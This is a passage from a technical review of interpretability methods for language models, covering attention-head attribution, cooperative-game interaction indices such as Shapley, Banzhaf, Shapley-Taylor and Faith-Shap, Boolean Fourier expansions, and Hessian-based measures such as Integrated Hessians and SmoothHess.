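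Competition can also create a gate that no single score contains. If position B has a score of 4 and the same ten positions have scores of 0, B gets 85% of the attention. Adding a position A with a score of 8 reduces B's share to 2%, so the head attends to B only if A is absent. B's own pair terms are identical in both cases. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who introduce a tool for examining attention heads in *HeadVis*, want to know how often heads use such priority rules, but they have looked only at one query and one key at a time, which can't reveal them. QK attribution provides terms for every position, including negative terms, but someone still has to look through these by hand to find the competitors that matter.

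Heads can also compensate for one another. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when they stop one head from attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they freeze the attention of the heads they aren't steering, they can get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. Expanding one head's score doesn't reveal this backup, since the later head's score may be low on the normal run.

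### Beyond a single prompt

The query and key feature pairs from one prompt don't establish a general rule for what an attention head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

They also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a query for such content, using different features for multiple choice, sentiment classification and dialogue. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

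A third head attends from a country to places outside it, a rule they could test. In 185 sentences that each listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. The country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities, so the product of query and key gave its own cities lower attention scores. The rule accounts for only part of what the head does in ordinary text.

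A full description of a head would have to cover every pair of query and key features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an earlier post, trains a mask that removes the pairs a head doesn't need. Jermyn and colleagues instead tried to learn matched features, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features for induction, the copying of earlier sequences, accounted for nearly all of the features' effect.

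### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for general rules that predict when a feature in a head's output will be active. They describe three kinds:

- A skip-gram rule needs a key feature somewhere earlier and a query feature at the current token. One feature in GPT-2 small is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".
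- An absence rule adds a distractor, a key feature that draws attention away and suppresses the output. A feature for the "com" in web addresses is weaker if "twitter" appears in the text.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature is more active when the word "games" appears several times.

A skip-gram is an AND gate, and an absence rule is an AND NOT gate. The absence rule captures the competition that pair scores miss. To keep the search manageable, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features that most promote an output feature, then the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each key feature, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They describe the output feature as an OR over the best of these pairs.

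They tested the skip-gram rules on 100 features per head in GPT-2 small and found that around 100 rules describe a majority of the features well, though results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate each feature's strongest examples from examples where it was inactive. More than a quarter of features had a distractor, and 5–25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the feature's activation fell further with each copy.

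Under the rules, any one pair of query and key features is enough to produce attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a real score sums many pairs, so a favourable pair may not produce attention if another, such as one that penalises distance, outweighs it. Describing such a head would require weights and a threshold.

### Tracing circuits through attention signals

ACC++, the method of Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works on the original model and needs no dictionary. It avoids the quadratic number of pairs by factoring the matrix W with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the score as

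score(q,k) = Σ_r (x_q · u_r) σ_r (v_r · x_k)

Each query direction u_r now interacts with only one key direction v_r. The number of terms is at most the dimension of the head's queries and keys, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

A candidate signal is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the candidates on each side by applying Integrated Gradients to the attention weight itself, so the ranking reflects competition from other positions. It then removes the top candidates one after another until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the procedure repeats for the heads that wrote them. Because the removals accumulate, the procedure can find redundant signals that removing each one alone would miss.

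The circuits are much smaller than those from the group's previous method, which used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly", the average circuit for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 edges to 215. For 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. This criterion separates signals from noise but doesn't show that the descriptions are good.

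Some of the signals form recognisable conjunctions. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads in GPT-2 small write a signal meaning roughly "second item in a parallel pair" on "Kelly", and another head writes the same signal on "to". A later head attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the answer is the first name instead, the later head responds to more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit listing only the heads would look much the same in both cases.

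ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Kamath and colleagues follow edges through the MLPs, but only with gradients. So neither method connects the products in attention to the thresholded gates of a transcoder.

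## Interaction indices from cooperative game theory

Scoring groups of inputs as well as single inputs is one way to capture the interactions that first-order scores miss. Cooperative game theory, the study of how players share what they earn together, has several rules for scoring groups, called interaction indices. The inputs are the players, and v(T) is again the output for a coalition T. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) list current uses of these indices, including in language models, in models that match images with text, and in the valuation of training data.

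The difficulty is that two inputs can interact differently depending on what else is present. For a group S and a coalition T that contains none of its members, the interaction within S in the presence of T is

Δ_S(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L)

where L runs over all subsets of S. For a pair this is the familiar second difference, measured with T switched on. With T empty it is the Möbius term I(S). A three-input AND and a 2-of-3 threshold give these values for any pair:

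| Third input | Three-input AND | 2-of-3 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | +1 |
| Present | 1 | −1 |

In the 2-of-3 gate, any two inputs behave like an AND when the third is absent, because both are required. When the third is present, they behave like an OR, because either is enough and the other is redundant. An interaction index has to reduce the pair's values in these two contexts to one number.

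### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Let N be the set of all inputs, and let n, s and t be the sizes of N, S and T. The Shapley interaction index is

SI(S) = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} [t! (n−s−t)! / (n−s+1)!] Δ_S(T)

The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the index is an average. In *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens explain it as drawing a size for T, with every size from 0 to n−s equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size at random. With three inputs, the T drawn for a pair contains the third input half of the time. The pair score is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ for the AND, and ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 for the 2-of-3 gate.

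The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition the same weight:

BI(S) = (1 / 2^(n−s)) Σ_{T⊆N∖S} Δ_S(T)

With three inputs the pair scores are again ½ and 0, but the two indices soon differ as inputs are added. When there are many inputs, most coalitions contain about half of them. With 98 inputs outside the pair, for example, more than 95% of the coalitions contain between 40 and 60. In a ten-input AND, a pair interacts only when all eight other inputs are present, so its Banzhaf score is 1/256, while its Shapley interaction score is 1/9.

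Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived both indices from axioms. Three of the axioms are common to both:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: relabelling the inputs relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
- Dummy: an input that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount as its own score, and has no interactions.

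*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, restates the result that any index satisfying linearity and the dummy axiom must be a weighted sum of the values Δ_S(T). A recursive axiom then builds the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. The score of a pair is one input's score in a game where the other input is always present, minus its score in a game where the other is always absent.

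The remaining choice is how to score single inputs. If the scores must add up to the whole change in output, they are Shapley values, and the Shapley interaction index follows. The Banzhaf index instead comes from a condition called 2-efficiency, which requires that when two inputs are fused into one that is present or absent as a whole, its score equals the sum of their separate scores. This property is attractive for grouping features into supernodes. In the 2-of-3 gate, each input has a Banzhaf score of ½, and two of them fused have a score of 1. Their Shapley values are ⅓ each, but the fused input has a Shapley value of 1, not ⅔. 2-efficiency covers only one merger of two inputs, because merging changes the scores of the others.

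Neither index divides the output among groups of inputs. Under the Shapley interaction index, the scores for single inputs already add up to the whole output before the pair scores are counted. For the three-input AND, whose output is 1, the single scores add up to 1 and the pair scores to another 1½.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted scores that do add up. Their index starts from a chosen order k, the size of the largest group that gets a score:

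ST(S) = Δ_S(∅), if s < k

ST(S) = (k/n) Σ_{T⊆N∖S} Δ_S(T) / C(n−1, t), if s = k

Here C(n−1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n−1. The scores of all groups up to size k sum to v(N) − v(∅). At order one, the index is the Shapley value. At order two, the score of a single input is its effect when it alone is added to the baseline, which is the denoising effect.

The formula for the largest groups also has a reading in terms of random orders. Put the inputs in a random order, and let T be the set of inputs that come before every member of S. A third input comes before both members of a pair one time in three, so the pair score is ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ for the AND, and ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓ for the 2-of-3 gate. (Under the Shapley interaction index, the pair is first fused into one player, and the third input comes before it half of the time.)

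This index's additional axiom covers groups larger than the chosen order k. If the function is an AND of t inputs, with t greater than k, groups of fewer than k inputs score zero, and the groups of k inputs within the AND share the output equally. At order two, each of the 45 pairs in a ten-input AND scores 1/45. Under the Shapley interaction index, the pairs' scores add up to 5 instead of 1, and Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this inflation grows with the size of the AND.

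They illustrate the problem with x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3. Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair c/3, as one might expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. One can restore the total by subtracting half of an input's pair scores from its Shapley value, but then each single score is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't restore the total.)

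### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, begin with a different aim. Choose scores for all groups up to size k, predict v(T) by adding up the scores of the groups inside T, and make the predictions as accurate as possible. More exactly, the scores minimise the weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, where a coalition of size t has the weight

(n−1) / (C(n, t) × t × (n−t))

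and the predictions for the empty and the full coalition must be exact. Among indices defined by such a fit, this is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the requirement that all scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The solution is

FS(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s) × [s/(k+s)] × C(k, s) × Σ_{T⊃S, t>k} [C(t−1, k) / C(t+k−1, k+s)] × I(T)

Each Faith-Shap score is the group's own Möbius term plus a correction from every group that contains it and exceeds the chosen order. Unlike Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap distributes part of those larger groups' terms to groups of every size up to that order, and the sign of the correction alternates with group size.

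For the two small gates, the scores follow directly from the fit. Let a be the score of each input and b the score of each pair. The prediction for the full coalition must be exact, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = ⅓ − a. The prediction is a when one input is present and 2a + b = a + ⅓ when two are, and both coalition sizes have equal weight.

For the AND, both of these outputs should be 0. The error is a² + (a + ⅓)², which is smallest at a = −⅙, so b = ½. For the 2-of-3 gate, the outputs should be 0 and 1. The error is a² + (a − ⅔)², which is smallest at a = ⅓, so b = 0.

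### The two gates compared

| Index, up to pairs | AND: single | AND: pair | AND: total | 2-of-3: single | 2-of-3: pair | 2-of-3: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | ¼ | ½ | 2¼ | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor gives the two gates identical scores. Faith-Shap separates them, but it gives the 2-of-3 gate exactly the same scores as the plain average (x1 + x2 + x3)/3, which has no interactions. Like first-order attribution, these indices can't distinguish every gate, because they use only a few scores that must add up to the output.

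The predictions show what each index gives up:

| Inputs present | AND | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | 2-of-3 | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −⅙ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅙ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap halves the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor for both gates, as one would expect of a best fit, but its scores are easy to misread. For an AND, an input's score of −⅙ offsets some of the excess from the pairs. It can look as if the input suppresses the output, although adding an input to this gate never lowers it.

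Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap each have an example in their favour. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it "unexpected" that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair in a majority gate a score of zero, since the output depends on how the inputs combine. The later Faith-Shap also gives zero to every pair in the three-input majority. Tsai and colleagues reply with a task for 11 workers. A team of fewer than two earns nothing. In larger teams, each worker adds 1 and each pair subtracts p, because the two may not cooperate. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the formula's 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each worker 0, because a worker alone earns nothing, and each pair +0.1, which has the wrong sign for describing teams of several people. With p = 0.2, the full team earns 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although teams of 2 to 10 all earn something.

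Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, call Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters, and note that it recovers a function exactly if the function has no interactions above the chosen order. Shapley-Taylor also does this. At order three, both indices reproduce the two gates exactly, with scores equal to the Möbius terms. The indices differ in how they handle interactions above the chosen order.

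### Which contexts count

All four indices average the same quantity and differ only in the weights. Suppose that each input outside the pair is present with probability x, independently of the others. The average interaction of the pair is then x for the three-input AND and 1 − 2x for the 2-of-3 gate. (This average is the second derivative of the multilinear extension of v.) Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a broad class of indices, including the Shapley and Banzhaf ones, are weighted averages of this quantity over x. The pair scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order two have the same form.

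| Index | Weight on x | AND | 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | x = 0 only | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − x) | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Shapley interaction | equal for all x | ½ | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | x = ½ only | ½ | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6x(1 − x) | ½ | 0 |
| All others present | x = 1 only | 1 | −1 |

The choice of index therefore depends on what one wants to measure. Shapley-Taylor emphasises a pair's interaction when few other features are present, and Faith-Shap emphasises it when an intermediate number are present. The last row is the relevant one for ablating two features in an otherwise normal run of a language model, and computing it takes only four runs. It identifies the pair as conjunctive in the AND and redundant in the 2-of-3 gate, but only on that prompt and with everything else intact.

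A pair score of zero does not prove that two inputs act independently. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), which discusses models of decision-making, follows the usual practice of associating a positive score with conjunctive behaviour, like taking a minimum, and a negative score with disjunctive behaviour, like taking a maximum. In the 2-of-3 gate, each pair scores zero because its interaction is +1 in one context and −1 in the other, which average to zero. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a zero means only that a group has no simultaneous interaction on average.

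Zeros of this kind are common in threshold gates. When all n inputs are interchangeable, the terms of the Shapley interaction index for a pair cancel one another until only this is left:

SI(pair) = (noising effect − denoising effect) / (n − 1)

where both effects are those of a single input. Any gate with an on/off output that needs at least two inputs, but not all of them, has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 0. Every pair in it scores exactly zero. For a 4-of-5 gate with an output of 0 or 1, the Banzhaf score of a pair is ¼, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 1/10. Someone who screened the inputs of a transcoder feature for pairs with a large Shapley interaction score would find its ANDs and ORs and miss everything in between.

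These indices take v as given. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to define v when some inputs are absent. One fills in the absent inputs from a reference, regardless of the inputs that are present, and the other averages over their conditional distribution given the inputs that are present. The two agree only when the inputs are independent, so the choice between them can change an index's scores for the same model.

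### Word pairs in practice

When the inputs are words, the pair scores are often sensible and can capture phrases that single-word scores would represent poorly. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap at order two on a BERT language model that classifies film reviews from their first two sentences with 82% accuracy. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but the pair scores +0.818. In a review that calls something "the only good element" of a poor film, "only" and "good" each have a positive score, but the pair scores −0.375.

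Dhamdhere and colleagues used the Shapley-Taylor index to find negation in a different sentiment model. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the model's score. They also applied the index to a model that answers questions about a passage, where it matched "total touchdowns" in the question with the same words in the passage.

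These are selected examples, and they concern words, whose meanings give a reader some idea of which interactions to expect. A model's inner features are harder to check this way. Exact scores also require the output for all 2ⁿ coalitions, so Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to choose a small set of influential words, then looked for interactions among those. This is a reasonable way to reduce computation, but it selects inputs by their first-order scores. An input to min(x1, x2) can have an Integrated Gradients score of 0, and the first step would then exclude it.

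### The Boolean Fourier expansion

The Möbius transform writes a function as a sum of ANDs. The Boolean Fourier expansion writes it as a sum of parities instead. As *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) defines it, the parity function χ_S is 1 if an even number of the inputs in S are present and −1 if an odd number are. Every function of n on/off inputs is a sum

f = Σ_{S⊆N} F(S) χ_S

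and the coefficient F(S) is the average of f × χ_S over all 2ⁿ coalitions. The coefficients are also Banzhaf scores on another scale, since BI(S) = (−2)^s F(S).

An input x_i, which is 0 or 1, equals (1 − χ_i)/2. The three-input AND is therefore

x1x2x3 = ⅛ (1 − χ_1)(1 − χ_2)(1 − χ_3)

and multiplying this out gives eight terms, each with a coefficient of ⅛ or −⅛. The 2-of-3 gate is

½ − ¼(χ_1 + χ_2 + χ_3) + ¼ χ_123

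with no pair terms, in agreement with its Banzhaf pair scores of zero.

The same multiplication for an AND of d inputs gives 2^d Fourier coefficients of size 1/2^d. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) gives this as its reason for preferring the Möbius form for functions made of ANDs. A ten-input AND has one Möbius term, with coefficient 1, but 1,024 Fourier terms with coefficients of size about 0.001. For parities, the Fourier form is shorter. The function that is 1 when an odd number of ten inputs are present has only two Fourier terms, ½ and −½ χ_N, but 1,023 nonzero Möbius terms.

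The Fourier form is easier to truncate than the Möbius form because different parities are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all coalitions. Dropping every Fourier term above a chosen size therefore leaves the best fit of that order when all coalitions count equally. Möbius terms lack this property because ANDs overlap. Whenever all ten inputs are present, so is every smaller group of them, so dropping the Möbius term for a large group requires adjusting the terms for smaller groups to compensate.

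The three-input AND shows the difference. Dropping its only Möbius term leaves a prediction of 0 everywhere, which is wrong by 1 when all three inputs are present. Dropping the Fourier term for all three inputs leaves, in the original variables,

⅛ − ¼(x1 + x2 + x3) + ½(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)

which is wrong by exactly ⅛ on each of the eight coalitions. The ½ on each pair is its Banzhaf score. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, describe this connection in general: the Banzhaf scores of groups of size k are the leading coefficients of the best fit of order k. Faith-Shap is the corresponding fit with Shapley weights, and with the empty and full coalitions held exact.

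However, an approximation can fit well over all coalitions and still miss a large AND. A random coalition contains all the inputs of a ten-input AND with probability 1/1,024, so predicting 0 every time is almost always correct. A method that keeps only the large Fourier coefficients would discard the AND.

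## Second derivatives, Taylor terms and Integrated Hessians

Second derivatives may measure interactions with less computation than interaction indices, which require the model's output for many coalitions. The second derivative of an output with respect to two inputs measures how the effect of one changes as the other increases. The Hessian, H, contains these derivatives for every pair of inputs. It works well where a network is smooth, but transcoder features compute their ANDs at thresholds, and the Hessian is zero on both sides of a threshold.

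### Taylor terms around the baseline and around the input

Let x′ be the baseline, x the input and Δ_i = x_i − x′_i. The second-order Taylor expansion around the baseline is

f(x) ≈ f(x′) + Σ_i Δ_i ∂f/∂x_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j Δ_i Δ_j H_ij

with all derivatives taken at x′. Each pair appears twice in the double sum, so its full term is Δ_i Δ_j H_ij. The expansion around the observed input has the same form, with derivatives taken at x and changes of −Δ_i that remove the inputs.

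Both expansions are exact for the product x1x2, which has no derivatives above the second. With a baseline of zero, the slopes at (0,0) are 0 and H_12 is 1, so the pair term supplies the whole output of 1 at (1,1). At (1,1) itself the slopes are 1, and the expansion predicts that removing both inputs leaves

1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

The last 1 is the pair term. It corrects the double count that comes from adding two separate removals.

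With a third input, the two expansions measure different things. In x1x2x3, the second derivative for each pair is the pair's interaction with the third input held fixed. It is 0 at the baseline, where the third input is absent, and 1 at (1,1,1), where it is present. The expansion around the baseline predicts an output of 0 at (1,1,1), where the true value is 1. The expansion around the input correctly predicts the output when one or two inputs are removed, but predicts 1 instead of 0 when all three are removed.

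In language models, most work stops at the first-order term. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change that a patch would make, so a single backward pass estimates the effect of patching each component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in one component's activation. It computes the vector Hδ by differentiating the gradient along δ, which avoids building the Hessian and takes about three times as long as attribution patching. The correction typically cut the error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for MLP neurons patched before their nonlinearity. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. On a name-completion task with Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

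Most of the curvature that Zhang and Wang corrected came from the layers after the patched component. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own second derivative and almost uncorrelated with it, so it could not have been worked out from the neuron's activation function.

This method corrects each component's separate score but leaves out the cross terms δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, which are the interactions between components. Accurate first-order scores are therefore no evidence that pairs don't interact. The gradient estimates for about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in each of two GPT-2 layers already correlated above 0.999 with the exact effects of patching one feature at a time, but the experiment didn't include patching two together.

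### The Hessian at a threshold

The Taylor expansions at (0,0) and (1,1) both miss the interaction in the gate ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (0,0) the gate is off and all its derivatives are 0, so the expansion is 0 everywhere. At (1,1) the slopes are 1 and the second derivatives are 0, so the expansion is the plane x1 + x2 − 1. This plane is correct when one input is removed, but it gives −1 instead of 0 when both are removed. The Hessian gives an interaction of 0 at both points, while the second difference is 1.

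For a smooth function, the second difference, which measures the interaction, equals the integral of H_12 over the square between the four corners. For the gate, this integral comes entirely from the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a derivative taken at a corner captures none of it.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that averaging a ReLU network's Hessians over random points near an input still gives zero, because the network is piecewise linear. Its output probabilities do have nonzero second derivatives, but these come from the softmax and reflect the scale of the output, not the gates inside the network.

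Smooth networks can have a similar problem. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network to compute XOR and found that its output had levelled off at every data point. The Hessian was therefore zero at those points, although the inputs interact strongly in the regions between them.

The original language model is better suited to second derivatives than its transcoder replacement. Many models use smooth activation functions in their MLPs, and the softmax in attention is also smooth, whereas most of the replacement model's nonlinearity comes from thresholds.

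### Integrated Gradients applied to itself

Janizek and colleagues deal with flat regions by collecting second derivatives along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, starts from the fact that an Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input:

IG_i(z) = (z_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(z − x′)) dα

One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients again, to find how much input j contributes to the score of input i. For two different inputs the derivation takes three steps:

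1. Differentiate IG_i(z) with respect to z_j. The slope inside the integral becomes a second derivative, and the chain rule adds a factor of α.
2. Move z along the line x′ + βΔ. The factor z_i − x′_i becomes βΔ_i, and the point inside the integral becomes x′ + αβΔ.
3. Integrate over β and multiply by Δ_j.

The result is

Γ_ij = Δ_i Δ_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ H_ij(x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ

When i and j are the same input, the factor z_i − x′_i also changes in the first step, and the product rule adds a first-order term:

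Δ_i ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ

Each row of the table Γ sums to that input's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole table sums to f(x) − f(x′).

For the product x1x2, H_12 is 1 everywhere, so at the input (1,1) Γ_12 is the average of αβ, which is ½ × ½ = ¼, and Γ_21 is the same. The diagonal second derivatives are 0, but the diagonal entries also include the average slope. The slope at the point (αβ, αβ) is αβ, so its average is also ¼. All four entries are therefore ¼, and half the credit for a pure interaction goes to single inputs.

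Zhang and Wang report the same shortfall. Second derivatives have a coefficient of ¼ in Integrated Hessians but ½ in a Taylor expansion. For a quadratic function, the other ¼ enters through the first-order term and is added to the diagonal. As a correction to attribution patching, Integrated Hessians did worse than Zhang and Wang's multi-step method on all nine tasks they compared, though they acknowledge that Integrated Hessians was designed for a different purpose.

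The ReLU gate needs one more step. If software computes the formula directly, every second derivative comes back as 0, both pair entries are 0, and the table sums to 0.31 instead of 1. (Checking the sum is a cheap way to catch this error.) Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus,

s_k(z) = (1/k) log(1 + e^(kz))

which is smooth and approaches ReLU as k grows. Its second derivative is a bump at z = 0 that becomes narrower and taller while its area stays at 1.

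In the limit, one can work out the entries by hand. Write u for αβ. Since α and β are uniform between 0 and 1, u has the density −ln u. At the point (u, u) the gate's pre-activation is 2u − 1, so the bump sits at u = ½, and it has an area of ½ because the pre-activation changes twice as fast as u. The off-diagonal entry is the area times u times the density:

Γ_12 = ½ × ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.17

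Each diagonal entry has the same 0.17 plus 0.15 from the first-order term, about 0.33 in all. The same calculation for other functions at (1,1) gives:

| Function | Each diagonal entry | Each off-diagonal entry | Credit to the pair | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x1x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AND, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1 |
| OR, min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −1 |
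| Average, (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians separates these functions and gets the signs right, but the sizes are harder to use. Someone who saw 0.35 for the pair and 0.65 for the single inputs would probably conclude that the gate is mostly additive, even though neither input has any effect alone.

On text, the sign of an interaction is often informative. Janizek and colleagues compared a transformer and a simpler convolutional network, both trained for sentiment, on "this movie was not bad". The transformer classed it as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The convolutional network classed it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In reviews with several negative adjectives, the adjectives interacted positively with one another because they were redundant, as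 in an OR, and each further adjective lowered the score by less than it would alone.

### Attribution operators of any order

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, develop a general theory of repeated attribution. They treat attribution to input i as an operator A_i that turns one function into another. A second-order attribution is A_iA_jf, a third-order one is A_iA_jA_kf, and so on. With Integrated Gradients as the operator, the second-order attributions are exactly Integrated Hessians. The operators give the same result in any sequence, and summing over one index recovers the attributions one order lower. In a model that only adds functions of single inputs, all mixed attributions are zero.

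They tested the theory on data from a known formula,

3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8

with some noise added. From 500 samples they fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, and its second-order and third-order attributions recovered the formula's groups. They also applied it to house prices in Taipei, where distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly. That model passes its output through a logistic curve, so some of the joint action could come from the output scale.

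With a baseline of zero, applying A_i to a product of powers multiplies it by input i's share of the total exponent. For x1x2 each share is ½, so every second-order entry is ¼ of the output and every third-order entry is ⅛. Single inputs get all the credit at order one, ½ at order two and ¼ at order three. For a three-input product, third-order attribution assigns 6/27 of the output, or 22%, to entries that involve all three inputs. A third-order method can therefore detect a three-way AND and still assign most of the credit to entries that involve only one or two inputs.

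Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that, for functions that equal their Taylor series, any linear method satisfying a continuity condition is fully determined by how it divides products of powers. They consider it a fault that Integrated Hessians gives part of x1x2 to single inputs, and they propose an "augmented" version. This version first gives every single input and every pair its own Möbius term, then applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains, which involves three or more inputs. With two inputs nothing remains, so the pair's score is the second difference, which is 1 for both the product and the ReLU gate and can be computed without derivatives.

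### Softplus and Gaussian smoothing

Softplus needs no retraining, but k has to be chosen, and the choice strongly affects a Hessian taken at a single point. At (1,1), where the gate's pre-activation is 1, the second derivative is 0.0005 with k = 10 and stays below 0.23 for every k, although the second difference of the original gate is 1. Integrating along the path is more robust because the path crosses the bump in the second derivative. With k = 10, Γ_12 is still 0.17.

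Smoothing also changes the gate. With k = 10, one input alone now produces an output of 0.07, and the second difference falls to 0.86. A larger k keeps the gate closer to the original but takes more computation, because the bump being integrated is narrower and needs more integration points. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points that grows with the square of k. In practice, they found that fewer than 300 points were enough, and often around 50 were.

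Torop and colleagues object that softplus smooths every neuron separately, which gives little control over the effect on the output. Their method, SmoothHess, smooths the output instead. It replaces f(x) with the average of f(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and takes the Hessian of that average. They prove that one can estimate this Hessian using only ordinary gradients, by averaging

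Σ⁻¹ ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ

over many random draws and making the result symmetric. The estimate works because the gradients differ on the two sides of a kink. If nudging input 1 upwards tends to raise the slope for input 2, the two interact.

The size of the noise determines how far away a kink can be and still affect the measured interaction. For the gate at (1,1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input gives an interaction of almost 0, because the noise rarely reaches the threshold. A standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.02, and 0.5 gives 0.21. The interaction never exceeds about 0.24, whatever the noise level. SmoothHess therefore measures the average curvature in a neighbourhood, and removing two inputs completely may move the model well outside that neighbourhood.

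SmoothHess described neighbourhoods better than softplus in experiments by Torop and colleagues. In a toy problem, they trained a network to reproduce K·x1x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, SmoothHess gave an interaction close to the average, 2.5, at every noise level except the very smallest, while the softplus Hessian hardly ever did. On three image datasets, they used each method's gradient and Hessian to predict the network's outputs within a given radius. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons, even though they tried only three noise levels for it and over a hundred values of k for softplus. For a CIFAR-10 class score at the smallest radius, its mean squared error was 0.00098, compared with 0.0021 for softplus and 0.013 for the smoothed gradient without a Hessian. The study did not test features inside a language model.

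### Finite differences

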